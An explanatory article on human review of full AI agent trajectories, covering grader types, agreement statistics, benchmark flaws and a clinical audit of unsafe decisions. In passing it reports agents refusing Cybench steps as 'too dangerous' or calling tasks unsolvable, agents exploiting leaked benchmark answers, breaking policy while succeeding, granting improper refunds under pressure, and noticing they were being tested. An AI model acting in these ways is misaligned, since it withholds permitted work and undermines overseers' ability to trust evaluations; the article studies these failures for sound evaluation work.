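# Human review of full AI agent trajectories: reliability, cost and use in high-consequence tasks

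## Agent trajectories, graders and the measures of agreement

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. It receives a goal, picks an action such as searching a database or editing a file, reads the result, and picks the next action until it submits an answer or hits a limit. A chatbot waits for a new message after each answer. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes agents from chatbots by their autonomy, tool use and sequential decisions. Companies use agents for customer service, software maintenance and insurance paperwork, and a single run can move money or send a message that nobody can take back.

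Every agent run leaves a record, which engineers call a transcript, trace, log or trajectory. It contains, in order, the instructions, the model's reasoning where the provider exposes it, the tool calls and their results, and the final output. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) compare it to a sandwich, with inputs and outputs on either side of an execution loop that may run for a few tool calls or thousands of steps. They warn that the inputs can be hard to reconstruct because the test, the software around the model and the model's provider each supply part of them.

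In human review of full trajectories, a person reads the full record of an agent's run and judges the steps as well as the result. Two cheaper alternatives are to check only the result or to have another language model read the record. The evidence on whether people review well enough to justify the extra cost, and for which tasks, is easier to follow with an example run.

### A refund in seven steps

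In an invented example, an online shop has a support agent that can look up accounts, read orders, issue refunds and close tickets. Shop policy requires the agent to tell the customer the amount of any refund and the card that will receive it, then wait for an explicit yes before issuing it. A customer writes that a new kettle leaks and asks what the shop can do.

| Step | What the agent does | What comes back | Order status afterwards |
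|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks the customer for an email address and postcode | The customer sends both | Delivered |
| 2 | Calls the account tool with those details | One matching account | Delivered |
| 3 | Calls the order tool | Kettle, £38, card payment, delivery nine days ago | Delivered |
| 4 | Calls the policy tool | Refunds allowed for 30 days; customer must say yes first | Delivered |
| 5 | Calls the refund tool for £38 to the original card | Success | Refunded |
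| 6 | Tells the customer that £38 is on its way | "Thanks, that's fine" | Refunded |
| 7 | Calls the ticket tool to close the case | Success | Refunded |

A step is one model output or one tool call. Steps 1 and 6 are messages to the customer, and the other five are tool calls, meaning structured requests that the software around the model executes. The last column shows part of the intermediate state, meaning the condition of the shop's records between steps.

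The database ends in the correct state, with the right amount credited to the right customer and card, and the ticket closed. But step 5 broke the rule, because nobody had asked the customer. This customer was content with the result, but if the customer had wanted a new kettle, the run would have failed. Step 5 would then have been the decisive error, which is the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

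The refund tool executed the call anyway, which is realistic because developers usually write only part of a policy into the tools. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test in which agents serve simulated customers of a shop and an airline. Its tools reject a payment method that is missing from the customer's profile, but the agent has to apply the airline's baggage allowances itself. The test cases in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of business workflows, also distinguish whether a backend operation can be called from whether it is right under the policy.

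Counting steps is harder than the table suggests. Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues (2026), in *Annotrace*, a tool for labelling agent runs, criticise existing software for leaving the smallest unit of execution unclear. If an agent makes three lookups from a single model output, some researchers would count one step and others three or four. The length of a run is also a poor guide to what is at stake. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe a run with 201 logged events and 98 agent actions. Only two of those actions changed anything outside the agent, and a reviewer has to go through all the events to find them. One renamed an account and the other sent a message to the wrong person.

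### Outcomes, steps and the three kinds of grader

Outcome grading scores only the final result. Yao and colleagues compute a reward $r = r_{action} \times r_{output}$, where each factor is 0 or 1. The first is 1 if the final database matches the one correct end state, and the second is 1 if the agent's messages contain the facts the customer needed. The kettle run would score 1. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, giving the example of a return that the agent issues without the user's confirmation. Their reason for accepting it deserves some weight. If designers write each task so that only one end state is correct, a quick comparison can replace what Yao and colleagues call "subjective and noisy human judgments".

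Trajectory review judges the steps of a run as well as its outcome. In Wang and colleagues' notation, a run begins in a state $x_0$. Each action $a_t$ produces an observed result $o_{t+1}$ and leads to a new state $x_{t+1}$, until the run ends in $x_T$. Task completion, $G(x_T)$, depends only on the final state. Policy-compliant completion also requires that every action $a_t$ is in the set of authorised actions and that certain invariants hold throughout the run. One such invariant is that the agent must not issue a refund before the customer agrees to it. The shop's database ends in the same $x_T$ whether or not the customer agreed, so a grader that takes only $x_T$ as input must give both runs the same score.

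Who does the grading is a separate matter from what they look at. In Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the company that makes the Claude models, engineers sort graders into code, models and people:

- Code checks compare database states, run unit tests or look for particular tool calls. They are fast, cheap and repeatable, and they break when an agent does something valid that the programmer did not foresee. One Claude model "failed" a flight-booking task after it found a loophole in the policy that served the customer better than the expected answer.
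- An LLM judge is a language model with a prompt to grade another model's work, usually against a written rubric. It copes with free text and open-ended tasks. Its verdicts can vary between runs, and Anthropic advises calibrating it against human graders.
- People get the label "gold standard" in Anthropic's list, along with "expensive" and "slow".

Using the first of those terms means assuming that human labels are reliable. This matters because an LLM judge tuned to match human reviewers also learns to miss the same problems they did.

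Any of the three can grade an outcome or a trajectory. Anthropic's guide describes a mix of graders for a refund agent. Code checks that the refund went through, that the agent verified the customer's identity, that the sum was no more than $100 and that the conversation stayed within ten turns, while an LLM judge scores empathy and clarity. The kettle run could pass every check, since none of them concerns the customer's consent. A check for consent would be easy to add once somebody had thought of it. The argument for a human reader is that a person with the policy open might notice a breach that nobody had listed in advance, but this needs testing.

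Step-by-step judging began with mathematics. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people mark each line of model-written solutions as positive, negative or neutral, and released the 800,000 labels as the PRM800K dataset. A grading model trained on those labels picked out correct solutions more reliably than one trained on final answers.

*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to agents with tools, and its annotators labelled 8,509 steps in 1,000 trajectories as +1, 0 or −1. This required some new decisions, partly because an agent's mistake, unlike a wrong line of algebra, may be an email already sent or a file already deleted. Agents also have to explore, so a sensible attempt that hits a dead web page gets a 0. Lightman and colleagues used labels only up to the first mistake, but Fan and colleagues also count every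 later step that depends on an error as wrong, until the agent repairs the error or moves to an unrelated subtask. Under that rule, the message in step 6 of the kettle run, which reports the unauthorised refund, would probably get a −1 along with step 5. One breach would then produce two −1 labels, so error counts from the two schemes are not directly comparable.

### Before the action or after the run

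In review before action, a person must finish reading before the agent's next consequential action takes effect. In the kettle shop, a reviewer would see steps 1 to 4 and the proposed refund, notice the missing yes, and hold the call. In review after the fact, the reviewer reads the finished trajectory and finds the breach after the £38 has gone. That is still useful for correcting the agent or compensating the customer, but it may not undo anything. Wang and colleagues point out that restoring an agent's saved state leaves its effects on outside services in place.

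Review before an action makes the agent and the customer wait, and the reviewer can't see the later steps that might explain an early choice. A team that reviews after the fact can take its time, read only a sample, and see how things turned out. The choice between the two depends heavily on whether the action is reversible. After-the-fact review is probably good enough for a £38 refund.

### Measuring agreement

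If human review is to serve as the standard, two reviewers reading the same trajectory should mostly reach the same verdict. The simplest measure of this is percent agreement, the share of items to which both gave the same label. It is misleading when one label is much more common than the other, as "sound" is in most successful runs.

Suppose two reviewers each label the same 100 steps. Each marks 10 as faulty, and 6 of those are the same steps.

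| | B marks faulty | B marks sound |
|---|---|---|
| **A marks faulty** | 6 | 4 |
| **A marks sound** | 4 | 86 |

They agree on 6 + 86 = 92 steps, so observed agreement $p_o$ is 0.92. Now suppose that each had scattered 10 faulty marks at random. Both would mark a given step faulty with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and both would mark it sound with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so chance agreement $p_e$ is 0.82. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the reviewers actually filled:

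$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.92 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} = \frac{0.10}{0.18} \approx 0.56$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and negative values mean agreement worse than chance. On Landis and Koch's scale, 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". Medical researchers often use these bands, though *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures* acknowledges that they are arbitrary.

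The same percent agreement can go with very different kappas, because chance agreement depends on how common each label is. Fan and colleagues report 89.1% agreement between their annotators, a little lower than the invented pair, yet their kappa is 0.767. These figures imply chance agreement of about 0.53, because their labels were spread more evenly over the categories. Skewed labels raise chance agreement and lower kappa. *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, a hospital study, reports that eight raters reached 97% agreement on one item with a kappa of 0.027 (in Fleiss' version, which allows more than two raters). Such low figures can be informative for trajectories, though some people see them as a fault in kappa. If two reviewers each flag 2 steps out of 100 and never the same ones, they agree on 96% of the steps but on none of the errors,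 and kappa is slightly below zero.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. For the two reviewers above, it also comes to about 0.56. According to *K-Alpha Calculator*, a guide to computing it, alpha works with any number of raters and can weight disagreements by distance, so that a disagreement between +1 and −1 counts for more than one between +1 and 0. It can also be computed when some ratings are missing, which helps when trajectories are long and no reviewer gets through all of them. Alpha does not separate random errors from systematic bias, a limit that *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* lists for kappa measures.

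Macro-F1 compares a grader with a trusted set of labels. For each label, precision is the share of the grader's uses of it that were right, and recall is the share of true cases that the grader found. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. Macro-F1 is the simple average of the F1 scores, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. With reviewer A as the reference, reviewer B has an F1 of 0.60 on faulty steps and 0.96 on sound ones, for a macro-F1 of 0.78. A grader that passed every step would be right 90% of the time but have a macro-F1 of only 0.47.

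Dubois and colleagues suggest choosing the measure based on the kind of question. Whether a tool call succeeded is a matter of fact, so one careful annotator can supply the reference labels, and precision, recall and F1 are appropriate. Judging tone or harmfulness requires several raters and a statistic such as alpha. Whether a yes was missing in step 5 is closer to a question of fact, while the courtesy of step 6 is more a matter of taste.

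None of the agreement measures shows that the reviewers are right. If the 100 steps contained 20 errors, each reviewer who flagged 10 steps would have caught at most half of the errors, and kappa would still be 0.56. Reviewer sensitivity is the share of real errors that a reviewer catches, and measuring it requires some independent knowledge of where the errors are.

### Human checks on deployed agents

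People already do a great deal of checking. The most cited figures come from *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners, 86 of whom described a system in production or in a pilot. According to its summary, 74% of deployed agents "depend primarily on human evaluation" and 68% execute at most ten steps before a person intervenes.

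Only 31 respondents answered the question about evaluation, so the 74% represents 23 teams, with an ordinary 95% interval of roughly 57% to 86%. Respondents could tick every method that gave them confidence in their system's outputs. LLM judges were chosen by 52% and rule-based checks by 42%, and 39% of teams combined an LLM judge with human checking. The 74% is therefore the share of teams that use human evaluation, and reading it as the share that "primarily" rely on it is an interpretation. The human category was also broad, covering expert review, crowdsourced ratings, citation checks and deliberate attempts to break the system.

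The 68% comes from 60 answers, and 47% of respondents chose the lowest option, four steps or fewer. The question was how many steps the system can run before it needs input from its user. Typing a postcode would count as input, even if the customer had not looked at anything the agent did. The survey ran from July to October 2025, and Pan and colleagues advise against treating its percentages as fixed estimates of prevalence.

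Their interviews describe experts helping to build test sets and acting as final verifiers in production. At one company, an agent that handles outages recommends an action, and engineers decide whether to carry it out. This is review before action, but the engineers can approve a recommendation without reading the steps that produced it.

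## What a check of the final result misses

An outcome grader would pass the kettle run even though the agent issued the refund without asking. To find out whether real agents do such things, Kirgis and colleagues read hundreds of published agent logs and compared what they saw with reports from organisations that test AI models. They sort the cases by whether people use the score to judge what an agent can do, how useful it would be at work or whether it is safe to deploy. An outcome check can mislead people on all three.

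### What people infer from a score

A score can overstate or understate ability. SWE-bench tests whether agents can fix bugs in real open-source software. Some agents found the later state of the code in a project's version history, which let them pass without working out the fix. CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers, understated the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 by 17% because its grader allowed too narrow a range around the expected numbers.

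Even an accurate score may be a poor measure of usefulness. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four developers who maintain three of the SWE-bench projects to review 296 AI-written code changes, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would not have accepted roughly half of the changes that passed the automated tests, even after an adjustment for inconsistency among them. METR does not treat this as a fundamental limit on the agents, which date from mid-2024 to late 2025 and could not revise their work after feedback. Because the maintainers reviewed finished code changes, their verdicts are good evidence for having people check an agent's output, but they don't show that reading its steps would add anything.

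The main argument for reading an agent's steps is that the agent can behave badly and still reach a correct result. Kirgis and colleagues cite tests in which web agents managed code repositories and shopped online under a written policy. The agents broke the policy in nearly 40% of the tasks they completed successfully.

### An airline test with 25 faulty tasks

Yao and colleagues defended outcome grading in τ-bench on the grounds that each task has only one correct end state. Kirgis and colleagues checked this for the benchmark's 50 airline tasks, using runs of 13 models that included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Their measure, pass^5, estimates the chance that an agent would succeed at a task five times out of five, averaged over $T$ tasks. If the agent tried task $i$ a total of $n_i$ times and succeeded $c_i$ times, then

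$$\text{pass}^5 = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\binom{c_i}{5}\Big/\binom{n_i}{5}$$

An agent that succeeded in nine of ten attempts at a task would score 126/252, or 0.5, on it, so the measure heavily penalizes occasional failures.

The researchers first looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, and for tasks on which the more capable models did worse. These patterns helped them write a rubric for two LLM judges, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The judges received failed runs with the policy and the expected answer, and classified each failure as the fault of the agent or the task. The researchers then checked all 50 tasks by hand and found faults in 25. In nine, the expected answer conflicted with the airline's policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions for the simulated customer, and eight had database or grading errors. Leaving out the faulty tasks raised the average pass^5 from 20.8% to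 40.0%.

Those averages imply a pass^5 of about 1.6% on the discarded tasks. Dropping tasks that hardly any agent passes would raise the average even if the tasks were sound, so the result depends on whether they were really broken. A team at Amazon provides some independent support that they were. It had examined the same 50 tasks by hand, and Kirgis and colleagues learned of its work only after finishing their own. The two teams agreed on 41 tasks (a kappa of about 0.64), including 20 that both flagged as faulty. The LLM judges flagged nearly all of the 25 tasks that Kirgis and colleagues considered faulty, but GPT-5 also flagged 12 that the researchers thought sound, and Claude flagged nine. These figures may make the judges look slightly better than they were, because the researchers did their manual check after the judges' first pass.

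Kirgis and colleagues also studied how agents respond to customers who push for an exception to the rules, which the simulated customer is told to do in 13 of the 25 sound tasks. An LLM judge counted how often each agent gave in and granted an improper credit, refund or upgrade. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in. Thirteen tasks is a small sample, but a gap that large would matter to an airline choosing between the two.

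The case for repairing τ-bench instead of reading its logs is fairly strong for the airline tasks. An improper refund changes the database, so an accurate outcome check would already mark the run as a failure, and the log would only add the reason. But no correction to the answer key would reveal a missing confirmation like the one in the kettle run. Kirgis and colleagues accept that, in theory, a benchmark with correct answers would make log reading unnecessary, but they doubt that designers can foresee every shortcut, especially as tasks get longer.

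### Logs from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran nine models on nine benchmarks, making 21,730 runs at a cost of about $40,000. Kapoor and Kirgis also worked on the τ-bench study, so the two studies are not independent. The team used Docent, which has a language model search transcripts for behaviour described in a rubric. The main analysis covered 1,634 transcripts from AssistantBench (web research), SciCode (scientific programming) and CORE-Bench.

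The rubric flagged violations of explicit instructions in 67.0% of failed AssistantBench runs, but also in 44.7% of successful ones. On CORE-Bench the figures were 62.8% and 28.1%, while on SciCode no successful run had a violation. The CORE-Bench violations were wrong labels or data types in a results file, which are probably harmless. On AssistantBench, though, the rubric flagged answers that the agent had not properly researched, such as a claim that a bar had wheelchair access when the agent had checked no source for it. An outcome grader gives a correct guess the same mark as a researched answer.

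Some findings are more about the tests than the agents. In eight AssistantBench runs, the agent found the expected answer online, in a copy of the benchmark or in a paper. In some of these runs it continued the task without using the answer, which was visible only in the log. Roughly 40% of failed tasks involved an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing software package. The team also found that an agent supplied with τ-bench had real test questions among its worked examples. The team had already spent about $1,000 on runs with that agent and threw out the results.

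The most alarming examples come from those discarded runs. One agent charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer with a budget of $1,000, and another refunded $200 when the rules allowed $100. Kapoor and colleagues don't report how often such errors occurred. A database check would presumably have failed both runs, but it would have given the same zero to an agent that declined to book anything, so the score doesn't show how serious these failures were.

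These rates come from an LLM judge. People read a sample of the transcripts it flagged and upheld 87% of 49 instruction flags on AssistantBench. Missed violations are much harder to find in long transcripts, so the reviewers did not estimate how many there were, and the true rates could be higher.

Departures from a procedure also differ greatly in importance. In *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems*, Gritta, Paul and colleagues (2026) wrote checklists of required steps for 20 research questions and had an LLM judge score agents against them. On one question about a Formula 1 race, GPT-4.1 found the right answer but scored 84 out of 100 for compliance, losing marks for adding up the points itself instead of running code. GPT-4.1-mini scored 97 but got the answer wrong. The study is tiny, but it shows why counting broken steps is a poor substitute for scoring the outcome. To know whether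 a bad step matters, someone has to estimate the damage it could do.

### A clinical audit of 300 cases

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, made that estimate for medical decisions. They replayed 300 cases through a total of 1,298 checkpoints, starting at admission and continuing at each later day or stage with new results. The cases came from a cardiology department in a Chinese teaching hospital, MIMIC-IV (a database of American hospital records) and ASCENT (a public set of teaching cases). At each checkpoint, an AI system saw the evidence available by then and its own earlier decisions. It had to name likely diagnoses, order tests, recommend treatment and say whether the patient should stay in hospital. At the last checkpoint, it also gave a final diagnosis. The outputs were not used in any patient's care.

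Seven systems worked on the hospital cases, including GPT-5.6 Sol, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Google's Gemma-3-27B and two medical models. The MIMIC-IV licence allowed only models that the researchers hosted themselves, so only four systems ran on that source. The same four ran on ASCENT.

Each decision received separate scores for clinical validity and potential harm. The scales run in opposite directions.

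| Score | Clinical validity (V) | Potential harm (H) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unacceptable: the evidence cannot justify it | None foreseeable |
| 1 | Suboptimal but defensible | Mild: minor, brief or easily reversed |
| 2 | Acceptable | Moderate: for example, delayed treatment or avoidable deterioration |
| 3 | (no such level) | Severe: a credible risk of death, permanent disability or major organ injury |

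A decision's validity score is that of its least valid element, and its harm score (H) is that of its most dangerous element, including actions the system should have recommended and didn't. Chen and colleagues call a decision potentially unsafe if H is 2 or 3. Separate scales make sense because an unnecessary blood test may be unjustifiable but nearly harmless.

An LLM judge, Qwen3.8-27B, scored every decision, but the headline rates are based on clinicians' ratings. Chen and colleagues drew 300 complete trajectories from 1,289, oversampling those the judge had flagged. Three annotators from a pool of ten with clinical backgrounds independently scored every decision in each trajectory, giving 4,116 ratings, and the median became the reference label. One of three senior physicians reviewed the 23% of decisions where harm scores differed by two or more levels, validity scores ranged from 0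 to 2, or an annotator disputed a critical treatment, discharge or emergency action. The senior physicians also reviewed a random tenth of the rest, and changed whether a decision counted as unsafe or unacceptable in only 2% of those.

The main measure is the share of correctly diagnosed runs that passed through an unsafe decision:

$$\frac{\sum_j w_j E_j U_j}{\sum_j w_j E_j}$$

Here $E_j$ is 1 if the final diagnosis in trajectory $j$ was acceptable, and $U_j$ is 1 if at least one earlier decision was potentially unsafe. The weight $w_j$ is the number of trajectories that trajectory $j$ represents, which corrects for the oversampling of flagged runs.

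| | Hospital | MIMIC-IV | ASCENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 96 | 96 | 108 |
| Checkpoints | 457 | 553 | 288 |
| Acceptable diagnosis, at least one potentially unsafe decision (95% interval) | 55.2% (42.9–66.9) | 76.2% (59.5–87.5) | 39.6% (25.8–55.3) |
| Acceptable diagnosis, at least one unacceptable decision (95% interval) | 24.8% (16.3–36.5) | 51.0% (34.9–66.9) | 24.3% (18.5–32.0) |

GPT-5.6 Sol reached an acceptable diagnosis in 91.6% of its hospital runs, and 35.2% of those runs included a potentially unsafe decision. Gemma-3-27B got the diagnosis right more often than DeepSeek-V4-Pro but more often made unsafe decisions on the way to it, so a buyer who compared only diagnoses would have wrongly ranked Gemma as the safer model. The most common failure was leaving out something urgent, which made up 42.0% of the failure types that physicians assigned in the hospital cases. Reviewers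 can easily overlook an omission because the log has no step that shows it.

A diagnosis score can miss unacceptable decisions made earlier in a run. Chen and colleagues also gave five of the systems the complete record from the start, including results that did not exist at the time of the decision. By the LLM judge's labels, 77.8% of final diagnoses were acceptable with the full record and 77.4% without it. However, 88.7% of runs with the full record included an unacceptable decision along the way, compared with 55.3% of runs without it. About half of the earlier decisions in the full-record runs explicitly relied on these future results.

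### Where the judge and the clinicians diverged

The clinicians agreed fairly well on diagnoses and poorly on harm, both with the LLM judge and with one another.

| Question | Judge and clinicians' reference label (Cohen's kappa) | Annotators with one another (Krippendorff's alpha) |
|---|---|---|
| Is the final diagnosis acceptable? | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Clinical validity | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Potential harm | 0.21 | 0.23 |

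The columns are not strictly comparable, because the kappas are for yes-or-no versions of each question, while the alphas for validity and harm use the full scales. Still, it would be unfair to blame the judge alone for a kappa of 0.21 when trained people reading the same decisions reached only 0.23. In a separate pilot, all ten annotators rated the same 50 suspected errors. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.28 on whether there was an error at all, 0.16 on whether the harm could be moderate or worse, and 0.04 on whether the decision was unacceptable.

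The judge mostly erred by overstating risk, however. It rated 50.0% of decisions potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% in the clinicians' reference labels. Combined with the kappa, these shares imply that the clinicians upheld only about a third of the judge's flags and that the judge missed more than a quarter of the decisions the clinicians thought unsafe. The clinicians gave a lower severity rating to 71.0% of the decisions that the judge rated severe. If Chen and colleagues had relied on the judge's labels, their hospital figure would have been about 77% instead of 55.2%.

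### How much of the 55% holds up

The more decisions a case contains, the more likely it is to include at least one unsafe decision. ASCENT cases average 1.7 decisions before the last, hospital cases 3.8 and MIMIC-IV cases 4.8. If each of these decisions independently had a 25% chance of being unsafe, the chance of at least one unsafe decision, $1 - 0.75^n$, would be about 38%, 66% and 75%. For the three models that ran on all the sources as single systems, Chen and colleagues report 39.6%, 63.6% and 76.2%. Real decisions within a case are not independent, so the close match is partly luck. But the gap between the teaching cases and the American records may reflect little more than the number of decisions in each case.

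Chen and colleagues anticipated this objection and recalculated the hospital figure using only the first two checkpoints that were followed by further decisions. It fell from 55.2% to 40.5%, and they conclude that their rates do not depend on trajectory length. That conclusion is too strong, because the drop is considerable, but the check does show that two decisions are enough to produce many unsafe routes.

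A strict judge has a similar effect, because one harsh rating marks the whole run as unsafe. On a quarter of the open models' hospital runs, the main judge found a potentially unsafe decision in 98.0% of those with an acceptable diagnosis, while GPT-6.1 Sol found one in 74.5%. To guard against this, clinicians set the scale, with three ratings per decision and senior physicians handling the widest disagreements. This removes the judge's bias, but the clinicians still disagree with one another, and random errors do not cancel out when a single flag marks the whole run. If a panel wrongly flagged one safe decision in ten, about 34% of runs with four safe decisions would still count as unsafe. Missed harms lower the share of runs counted as unsafe, though by less when a run has several unsafe decisions, because noticing one is enough.

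The clinicians also knew the patient's documented final diagnosis, which can cause hindsight bias. To limit this, Chen and colleagues had reviewers judge each decision on the evidence available at the time. The annotation pages opened checkpoints in order, locked each answer, and hid later evidence, the treating doctors' actions, the judge's scores and the system's identity. The judge's instructions also accepted defensible alternatives and prohibited penalties for missing a diagnosis before the evidence supported it. These precautions are sensible, but the reviewers still knew the diagnosis. No group of annotators worked without it, so the size of the bias is unknown. Its direction is also uncertain, because a reviewer may judge a missing test more harshly knowing that the patient had a heart attack, or more leniently knowing that the condition was stable.

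Potential harm is a forecast of what could happen if someone acted on the advice. In a real ward, a doctor or nurse might well notice that a drug was missing. Chen and colleagues warn against reading their labels as rates of patient harm. They did not rate the treating doctors' decisions on the same scales, so readers cannot tell from the audit whether 55.2% is worse than ordinary care.

The exact percentage is therefore uncertain, and it comes from one panel, one set of cases and a group of models that includes some weak ones. The more modest claim still holds, because a check of the diagnosis would have passed every hospital run with an acceptable diagnosis, yet 11.3% of those runs showed severe potential harm and 24.8% included a clinically unacceptable decision (lower limit 16.3%). Length and hindsight are unlikely to explain all of that.

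### Rejecting a decision and correcting it

In a second audit, Chen and colleagues tested whether feedback on a bad step leads to better ones afterward. They took the first actionable error in each trajectory, kept everything up to that point fixed, and let the same system continue through the next two checkpoints under different feedback. Some continuations got no feedback. Others were told only that the decision had not been accepted and that the system should reconsider. A third group got a structured correction stating the problem, the right action and the clinical reason, and a fourth got the same content in ordinary prose. Clinicians rated 150 of these events without knowing which feedback each continuation had received.

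| Feedback after the error | Error gone at the next checkpoint | New, unrelated unsafe problem within two checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 16.0% |
| Bare rejection | 24.8% | 19.7% |
| Structured correction | 73.6% | 30.2% |

Rejection alone worked no better than no feedback. A correction worked much better, and its format made no difference. The prose version resolved 72.6% of errors. The error was gone and the next decision was defensible and safe in 15.0% of events after a rejection, compared with 56.0% after a structured correction. But corrected runs also produced more new problems, by 10.5 percentage points (95% interval 1.9 to 19.1). Only 39.6% of corrected runs stayed free of both the old error and new unsafe decisions through the two checkpoints.

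Chen and colleagues suspect that the systems kept following corrections that new evidence had made out of date. In support, claims that the current evidence did not back made up 21.0% of the new problems after a correction and 13.0% after a rejection, but this accounts for only part of the increase. A simpler explanation for some of the rest may be that a system that rewrites its plan proposes more new things, each of which could be wrong. Annotators judged 72.0% of the corrections themselves clinically valid and thought that only 9.0% introduced a risk of their own.

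Two features of the design limit what the experiment shows about human reviewers. A language model wrote the corrections from the LLM judge's description of each error, so the experiment tested what feedback should contain, not how well people supply it. The judge also chose the errors, and the clinicians confirmed only 84 of the 150. In the other 66 cases, the system may have "resolved the error" by dropping a reasonable decision because it was told to. The advantage of the correction over bare rejection was slightly larger on the confirmed errors, at 54 points, so false alarms do not explain it.

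The result is discouraging for a company whose reviewers can only click "approve" or "reject", because an agent that gets no reason for a rejection is likely to repeat the mistake. Rejection can still prevent damage by stopping a payment or a message from going out. The replay could not measure that benefit because none of its decisions took effect.

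## How a trajectory review is carried out

Before the clinicians in Chen and colleagues' audit could rate any cases, the team had to decide who would read each case, what they would see and when, and who would resolve disagreements. Any team that reviews trajectories faces the same choices. Dubois and colleagues, many of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, describe seven steps in which a team defines its purpose, organises the logs, reads some of them, refines the question, builds a scanner (a program or LLM that searches logs for a pattern), validates the scanner against human labels and uses the results. People do most of their reading early on and again at validation. In a full human review, people label throughout, but most of the advice still applies.

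### The question and the record

The question "Why did the agent fail?" is too vague for two reviewers to answer the same way. Dubois and colleagues suggest starting with a broad question, reading some logs, and then narrowing the question to something a reader can point to in the text. In their example, agents did unexpectedly badly on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges. In some low-scoring runs, agents declined key steps as "too dangerous" or gave up halfway. The team then asked whether refusals were lowering the scores and defined four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal.

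The question also determines how much evidence a team needs. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of an agent that deletes databases. If the aim is to find such incidents, a handful of confirmed cases may be enough. Deletions are rare and easy to confirm by hand, so reviewers should focus on not missing any. A team that wants to state how often deletions happen also needs a representative sample and some idea of how many its reviewers missed.

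Besides the messages and tool calls, a complete record should contain the system prompt, the list of tools, the conditions that stop a run, and the raw result and any error message from each call. Kirgis and colleagues also advise including the grader's input, rubric and decision.

The grader's part of the record is easy to leave out, but reviewers need it to tell an agent's failure from a faulty answer key of the kind that spoiled half of the airline tasks. They also need the raw error messages. Dubois and colleagues note that in AgentHarm, a test of whether agents comply with harmful requests, researchers discovered only later that error messages contained a file path with the word "benchmark" in it. The path revealed to the model that it was in a test, and reviewers would have missed it in a tidied log.

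Dubois and colleagues also describe filtering out incomplete runs, which makes sense for measuring ability but would be a mistake in a safety review. If the kettle agent had crashed between issuing the refund and telling the customer, that incomplete run would be one of the first to read.

### Reviewers and rubric

Reviewers need to know the subject and the labelling procedure. For *OSWorld-Pro*, a test of agents that operate desktop computers, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) required candidates to have a bachelor's degree and at least six months' experience of labelling such agents. Candidates then had to pass tests in English, Linux and the labelling procedure, the last on two sample tasks with known answers. Tasks involving code went to a separate pool of technical annotators.

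Reviewers usually practise on shared cases next. For *LongRCA Bench* (2026), a collection of failed runs with human labels for the root cause, 22 master's and doctoral students began with 100 trajectories. The team used this practice to improve how the students moved through long histories and recorded evidence, but kept the definition of a root cause fixed. For *Counsel* (2026), a set of human verdicts on the errors that LLM judges flag, three annotators labelled the same 15 trajectories and then divided up the rest, while a senior annotator periodically checked their work. Since only one person labelled each remaining trajectory, the evidence that the three applied the rules alike comes mostly from those 15.

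The rubric turns the review question into labels. Dubois and colleagues wrote their rubric advice for LLM scanners, but nearly all of it also applies to human reviewers. They recommend describing every level in words rather than giving only a range such as 0 to 5, adding examples that do and don't fit, and including an "other" category for unforeseen cases. Everything that defines a label should be in the rubric. A rubric usually needs revision once it is used on real logs. In the Cybench work, the researchers noticed that some models dropped a task after claiming it was unsolvable, so they widened the definition of indirect refusal to include this. After such a change, someone has to recheck the earlier labels.

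Other ambiguities are harder to anticipate, such as the step Wang, Zhang and colleagues describe that adds both a feature and a bug to a program. Two careful reviewers can disagree about whether that step made progress, depending on which change they focus on, unless the rubric specifies an answer. In Huang and colleagues' *Annotrace*, a language model proposes a starting set of codes from a sample of the user's logs. This probably saves time, but the model's draft may also influence which problems the reviewer looks for.

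### Questions for each step

Once the rubric is ready, the reviewer goes through the steps in order, asking four questions that cover most of what can go wrong. The second failure in the last column is the breach that occurred in the kettle run. The other failures are invented variants of that run.

| Question | What the reviewer compares | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Does the reasoning follow from the evidence? | The agent's reasoning with the messages and results before it | The agent reads a 30-day limit and decides that a delivery nine days ago is too old |
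| Were the tool and its arguments right, and was the call allowed at that point? | The call with the request, the policy and earlier results | The agent refunds £38 before the customer has said yes |
| Did the agent read the result correctly? | The raw result with the agent's next message or call | The tool returns "pending approval" and the agent treats the refund as paid |
| Is the resulting state what the agent reports? | The shop's records with the agent's message | The agent promises £38 and the payment record shows £3.80 |

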